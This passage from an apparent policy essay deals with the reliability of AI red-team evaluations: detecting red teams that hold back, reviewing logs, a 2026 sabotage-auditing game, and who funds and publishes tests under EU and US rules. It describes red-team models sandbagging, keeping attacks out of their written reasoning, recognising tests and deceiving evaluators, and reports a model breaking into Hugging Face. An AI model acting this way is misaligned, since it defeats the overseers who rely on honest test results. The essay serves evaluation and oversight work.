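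A red team can hold back most easily here, because it only has to fail. The rule bounds the success rate only for the attack as the team performed it. If a caller mumbles through 300 phone calls, the evaluator can be confident only that mumbled calls rarely work.

### Predictions made beforehand

A suspicious result is easier to recognise if the evaluator has already written down what a competent red team should achieve, as the surprising wins at Y-12 showed.

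The forecasters shouldn't belong to either side, since blue team members will probably expect too little from the attackers and red team members may aim to match their own forecast. If three outsiders expect the help-desk attack to work between 20% and 50% of the time, and the red team reports 2%, the safeguard may be much better than they expected, or the caller may be much worse. The evaluator should say in advance how large a difference will trigger an investigation, and investigate unexpectedly high rates as well as low ones.

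Briand and colleagues describe software companies that compare each inspection with a historical average, on the theory that finding too few defects indicates a careless inspection. But a low count may also mean that the document was good. The comparison is reliable only if defect density is roughly the same across documents, and it probably varies much more across AI safeguards.

For an AI attacker, running the same attack with the safeguard switched off gives a better basis for a prediction. If the model succeeds in 70% of attempts without the safeguard and 5% with it, the safeguard probably caused the drop. If it succeeds in only 6% without the safeguard, the 5% mostly reflects the attacker's own limited ability. The old attack that never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, would have failed this check.

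The evaluator can also ask the red team after the exercise what share of the weaknesses it thinks it found, since an honest team may well know that it ran out of time. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors' own estimates had a median error of zero, meaning they guessed too high about as often as too low.

A red team that knows the predictions can easily satisfy them. Briand and colleagues warn that inspectors who have to reach a minimum number of defects may be tempted to stop at "a passing number". A red-team model could do the same by guessing what its developer expects, perhaps from the published results of an earlier model, and scoring slightly higher. It could also attack well with the safeguard off and badly with it on. Evaluators should therefore keep the predictions secret and, where they can, avoid telling the attacker whether the safeguard is on.

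### A second team reads the log

The checks above mostly produce numbers, but a second team that reads the first team's log can identify specific attacks the first team missed or gave up on too soon.

A summary can leave out much of the evidence in a log. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Anthropic ran in January 2026 with three versions of a Claude model trained to sabotage the company's work and two benign versions for comparison. An automated auditor tested the models in about 700 scenarios, produced some 2,100 transcripts and summarised the results. Its summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A human researcher then read the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour and correctly classified all five models within two hours.

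The automated auditor's notes on individual transcripts almost always recorded the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of which contained milder misbehaviour. This was an easy case, because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. It is still a good reason to read the worst transcripts instead of relying on averages.

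*AuditBench* reports a similar failure. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of earlier tests described this plainly, but the AI investigator that read them took it for flattery and missed the planted behaviour. A second reader might have interpreted the summaries correctly.

Reviewers should list the attacks they would try before they open the log, because reading it first may lead them to think like the red team. They can then check the log for attacks on their list that the red team never tried, and for leads that it noticed but didn't follow. In the payroll example, the log might record that someone found the help desk's number on the second day, with no later mention of it. The reviewers should call the help desk themselves. If the attack works, they have clear evidence that the red team's search was incomplete, and the company has a weakness it can fix.

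A red team that holds back can keep its best idea out of the log. A person can choose not to write it down, and a model may be able to leave it out of its written reasoning. The reviewers would then have to think of the attack themselves. Copies of the red-team model are less likely to do so, and they might also share its reasons for withholding the attack.

The team could also try the attack badly and record an honest-looking failure, such as "called the help desk ten times, refused each time". Reviewers can catch this by repeating a sample of the failed attacks with their own people. If a practised caller succeeds in four calls out of ten, the first team's record is hard to explain, since ten competent calls, each with a 40% chance of success, would all fail only about 0.6% of the time. The reviewers still wouldn't know whether the first caller was clumsy or dishonest, but they could replace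 the misleading figure with a better one.

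## Who should employ an AI red team and publish its findings?

Reviewers can check a red team's log only if the team's employer lets them see it. The employer usually also decides how much access the attackers get, when they must stop and what the public learns. As of late 2026, an AI red team may work for the developer whose safeguard it attacks, a contractor the developer pays, an independent institute or a government.

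### Four employers

A developer can give its own red team everything the company has, but it also chooses what to publish. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, a workshop summary, reports that Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

Contractors such as Irregular and Gray Swan have specialists that a developer may lack, but the developer pays them under a contract that outsiders rarely see. For example, the disagreement over whether Irregular's tests of Gemini should have allowed internet access became public only after the tests had gone wrong.

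An independent institute can take its money from donors, though an article in Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic support for outside assessments as unpredictable and too small. Even with donor funding, the institute needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

Governments can fund testing with taxes, and AISI argues that state bodies can also draw on national security expertise that others lack. The European Union's AI Office can demand access, but AISI has no regulation to enforce, so it depends on developers' cooperation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also works by agreement. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*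 (2026).

| Employer | Who pays | Access and time | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Whatever the developer allows | Developer |
| Contractor | Usually the developer | Set by contract | Set by contract |
| Independent institute | Donors, governments or fees | Set by agreement with the developer | Set by agreement; the evaluator, under the EU code |
| Government body | Taxpayers | By agreement in Britain and the US; by legal power in the EU | Government |

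### What the European code requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out detailed public terms for testing the most advanced models. Independent experts drafted it to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

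The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available as an online copy from the Future of Life Institute, requires companies to use state-of-the-art elicitation in testing and to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. Its suggested methods include more computing time, better tools and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was also the most successful method in AISI's auditing game. Companies must also test their safeguards under adversarial pressure and allow a safety margin for imperfect elicitation.

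These rules cover AI control evaluations, because the code lists loss of control among the risks that companies must assess. But the minimum standard for elicitation is to match what relevant misusers could do and how customers are likely to use the model. If the model has hostile aims of its own, there may be no human misuser to match, so a developer testing for that danger has to set itself a higher standard.

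Internal and external testers must receive adequate access to the model, which may include access to its internal activity and to a helpful-only version. They must also get enough computing power and engineering help to fix software faults and refusals that would make the model look weaker than it is. Under the code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for most tests.

Twenty business days is short compared with the time a determined attacker might take. The European Commission's (2025) glossary describes the outside attackers against whom companies must secure their models as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million to spend. If "several" means three, they have about 630 working days between them, while a red team of five with 20 business days has 100. The glossary's attackers are thieves trying to break into the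 company, so a test of something else might need less time, but the comparison shows that a test can meet the suggested minimum and still fall far short of a plausible adversary.

Companies must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already qualified as safe, or unless the company searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. A public call open for 20 business days counts as such a search. A company that couldn't find an evaluator must account for the extra uncertainty from the missing test when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

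The Commission's definition of independence is strict in principle. The evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. But the definition doesn't specify how large a fee creates dependence. A firm that earns 60% of its income from one developer plainly depends on it, and a university that earns 1% probably doesn't, but many contractors will fall between them.

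Another rule bars companies from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an external test without the evaluator's express permission. Otherwise, a developer could train its monitor to recognise the attacks and then report that the monitor had stopped most of them.

### Who sees the results in Europe

Under the code, external evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. The company must include any available reports from them in its own report to the AI Office. It must also describe how it elicited the model and what access and resources the testers had, and supply at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test.

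If a software error spoiled a fifth of the attempts, five random samples would include none of the spoiled ones about a third of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but its staff first need a reason to suspect a problem.

The public gets much less. A company has to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and it can remove details that are commercially sensitive or would weaken its safeguards. A reader of the summary may therefore learn that a red team tested the model without learning how hard the team tried.

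The Commission has been able to enforce the Act since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for the developers of the most advanced models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

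The office may have too few people to use these powers well. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had called for an AI safety unit of 100. A small unit can check whether a company has described its red team, but it would struggle to repeat many of the attacks.

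The AI Office also depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business news article, reports a complaint by Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. He said the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The AI Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. This could help a tester who, like the serving major but unlike Van Riper, still needs a promotion. The code also counts protecting whistleblowers from retaliation as a sign of a healthy company culture.

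### The secret American framework

The US government sees some models earlier, under secret terms. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit "covered frontier models" for review. According to CFR, a foreign-policy think tank, the order requests access for a cybersecurity review up to 30 days before a company releases the model to other "trusted partners". That is about as long as the European code's 20 business days, but the American figure is a maximum.

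Officials finished the detailed framework by early August and told companies that they would not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reported that it covers only closed models and does not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" capabilities that bring a model within its scope. Axios' earlier *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside knew who the trusted partners would be. According to Semafor, companies that were not at the briefings may decline to take part because they know too little about the terms.

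The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September it narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms of a related clearinghouse, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the scheme. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages and included a seven-page framework dated 31 July (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*). It withheld the framework under exemptions for classified information, material covered by other secrecy laws, and privileged internal documents. The refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses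 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, lists some of the remaining unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether companies can still share models with foreign governments. A restriction on sharing would matter for red teams because it could keep AISI from testing American models before release.

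Conner also argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a longer version of the argument, cites the Commerce Department's use of export controls to remove two Anthropic models from public access within two weeks of the order, and OpenAI's decision later that month to limit the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a critic of the administration, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also described the system to Semafor as "de facto licensing". The order disclaims any mandatory licence, and the Center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

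If Conner is right, developers have a strong reason to look good in the review. They might argue for a narrow test or hand over a version of the model that refuses to attack. Publishing the minimum access that testers must get would let outsiders see whether the government had accepted a weak test.

Some secrecy is reasonable because describing a successful attack could help criminals, but the government could publish the terms of a review without publishing the attacks. The NRC keeps its full adversary specification secret but has told Congress how many mock attacks it ran in a year and how many the guards stopped.

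Publication has become harder at CAISI too. In June, Gizmodo relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had not provided for public transparency either. A government tester that is independent of the developer may therefore still be unable to tell the public that a safeguard failed.

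### Inside knowledge and outside independence

Internal teams have practical advantages over outsiders. They know how the safeguard works, can attack early versions of it every week, and can read the company's private code without another organisation having to keep a copy secure. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for the leading developers, presents outside assessments as a complement to internal ones. Its members have an interest in that conclusion, but the security argument is sound, because every extra organisation with access to a powerful model is another place where someone could steal it or where it could escape through a badly configured test.

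Outside red teamers have less to lose from a bad result because their bonuses don't depend on the launch and they haven't spent a year building the safeguard. They are also more likely to question an assumption that everyone in the company shares.

The Frontier Model Forum sees three uses for outside assessments: confirming a developer's claims, testing them by independent methods, and adding expertise that the developer lacks. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders check how the developer ran its tests and whether its conclusions follow, while in a robustness assessment they use their own methods. Repeating the payroll company's email attack would confirm the 5% success rate, but only a team free to try something else might telephone the help desk. A developer that invites outsiders only to repeat its tests learns little about the attacks it missed.

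Outside testers can also have a conflict of interest, because a contractor who embarrasses a client may not get another contract. The article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the leading developers pool their money in a common fund for assessments. A tester's fee would then depend less on any one company's result. But if the developers also ran the fund, they might collectively prefer lenient testers. Campaigners had the same worry when the nuclear industry hired Wackenhut. It would be safer for someone outside the industry to assign the testers.

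Outsiders can also have reasons to exaggerate, so independence from the developer removes only one source of bias. A security firm may win customers by breaking a famous model, and an institute whose donors worry about AI may raise money more easily after an alarming result.

Who controls publication may matter more than who pays the red team. Suppose a safeguard has a serious hole, and five outside teams each have an independent 40% chance of finding it. If the developer can choose which report to release, there is a 99% chance that it will have at least one that misses the hole. If all five teams publish, the chance that none of them reports the hole is about 8%.

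Developers need to see a report before publication so that they can correct errors and remove details that would help an attacker. They should have a fixed period for this, such as 30 days, and the published version should mark what they removed. The evaluator should be free to state that the test was too limited to support a conclusion. One outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. If a contract allows only a pass or a fail, the developer may receive a pass that the evidence doesn't justify.

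For these reasons, companies should probably use both internal and external red teams. An internal team is best placed to find and fix weaknesses during development. When a company cites a success rate to justify releasing a model, that figure should come from outsiders who had access comparable to the internal team's and could publish a bad result.

### Separating the judge from both sides

Even an independent red team shouldn't decide whether its own attacks worked, because it may count doubtful successes. The developer shouldn't decide either, because it may dismiss real ones. A separate group of umpires can judge the attacks by criteria that both sides accepted before the test.

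Suppose an outside red team makes 200 attempts and claims 20 successes, a rate of 10%. The developer rejects eight of them and wants to report 6%. The umpires uphold three of the eight rejections, which leaves 17 successes. They also read the 180 recorded failures and find five successes that the automated grader missed, so the final count is 22, or 11%. The report should give all three figures and the reasons for the changes, so that a reader who disagrees with the umpires can recalculate.

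The umpires need access to the full logs and enough expertise to understand them. Officials at Y-12 lacked that expertise and had to show the test to the people who would take it. The umpires for an AI test could come from a second institute, with a regulator choosing them and a common fund paying them. This is slower and more expensive than letting the developer decide, so it makes most sense for the few tests on which a release depends.

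### What a report should disclose

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default, so that readers can judge a test's quality and limits and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible. According to AISI's summary of the advice, the exception is sensitive details, such as datasets about weapons or the wording of successful jailbreaks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the EU, has also issued best-practice guidance for outside evaluators.

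Readers need the information in the table below to judge the attacker's strength. The last column shows whether the European code lists each item for the company's report to the AI Office.

| What to disclose | What it tells the reader | In the EU code? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary specification | Which attackers the result covers | Partly, through risk scenarios |
| Access and help | Whether attackers knew the safeguard and had a helpful-only model | Yes |
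| Time, in working hours and tokens | Whether slow attacks had a chance | Yes, as part of resources |
| Spending | Whether a real attacker could afford much more | Partly, through computing budgets |
| People | How skilled they were, who paid them, and whether a few found most of the weaknesses | Partly, through staffing and the choice of evaluator |
| Rule changes | Whether organisers banned an attack after it worked | Not listed |
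| Failed and abandoned attempts | How often attacks failed, and which ideas nobody pursued | Partly, through results and samples |
| Edits before publication | What the developer removed | Not listed |

Almost none of this information would help an attacker. For example, a company can disclose that four people with full knowledge of its monitor's design spent 300 hours attacking it, without publishing any of the attacks.

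Two reports from 2026 show that such disclosure is feasible. Dziemian and colleagues reported the number of attempts as well as successes in Gray Swan's smaller contest, and showed how few of the participants did most of the attacking. Readers can therefore judge the real size of the red team.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported that the automated auditor's summary in Anthropic's sabotage game missed most of the saboteurs, which is the kind of result a developer has most reason to leave out. An internal team can evidently publish a failure. But this was a research exercise, and no product launch depended on it, so it is weak evidence of what a company would publish if a red team defeated its main safeguard a week before release.
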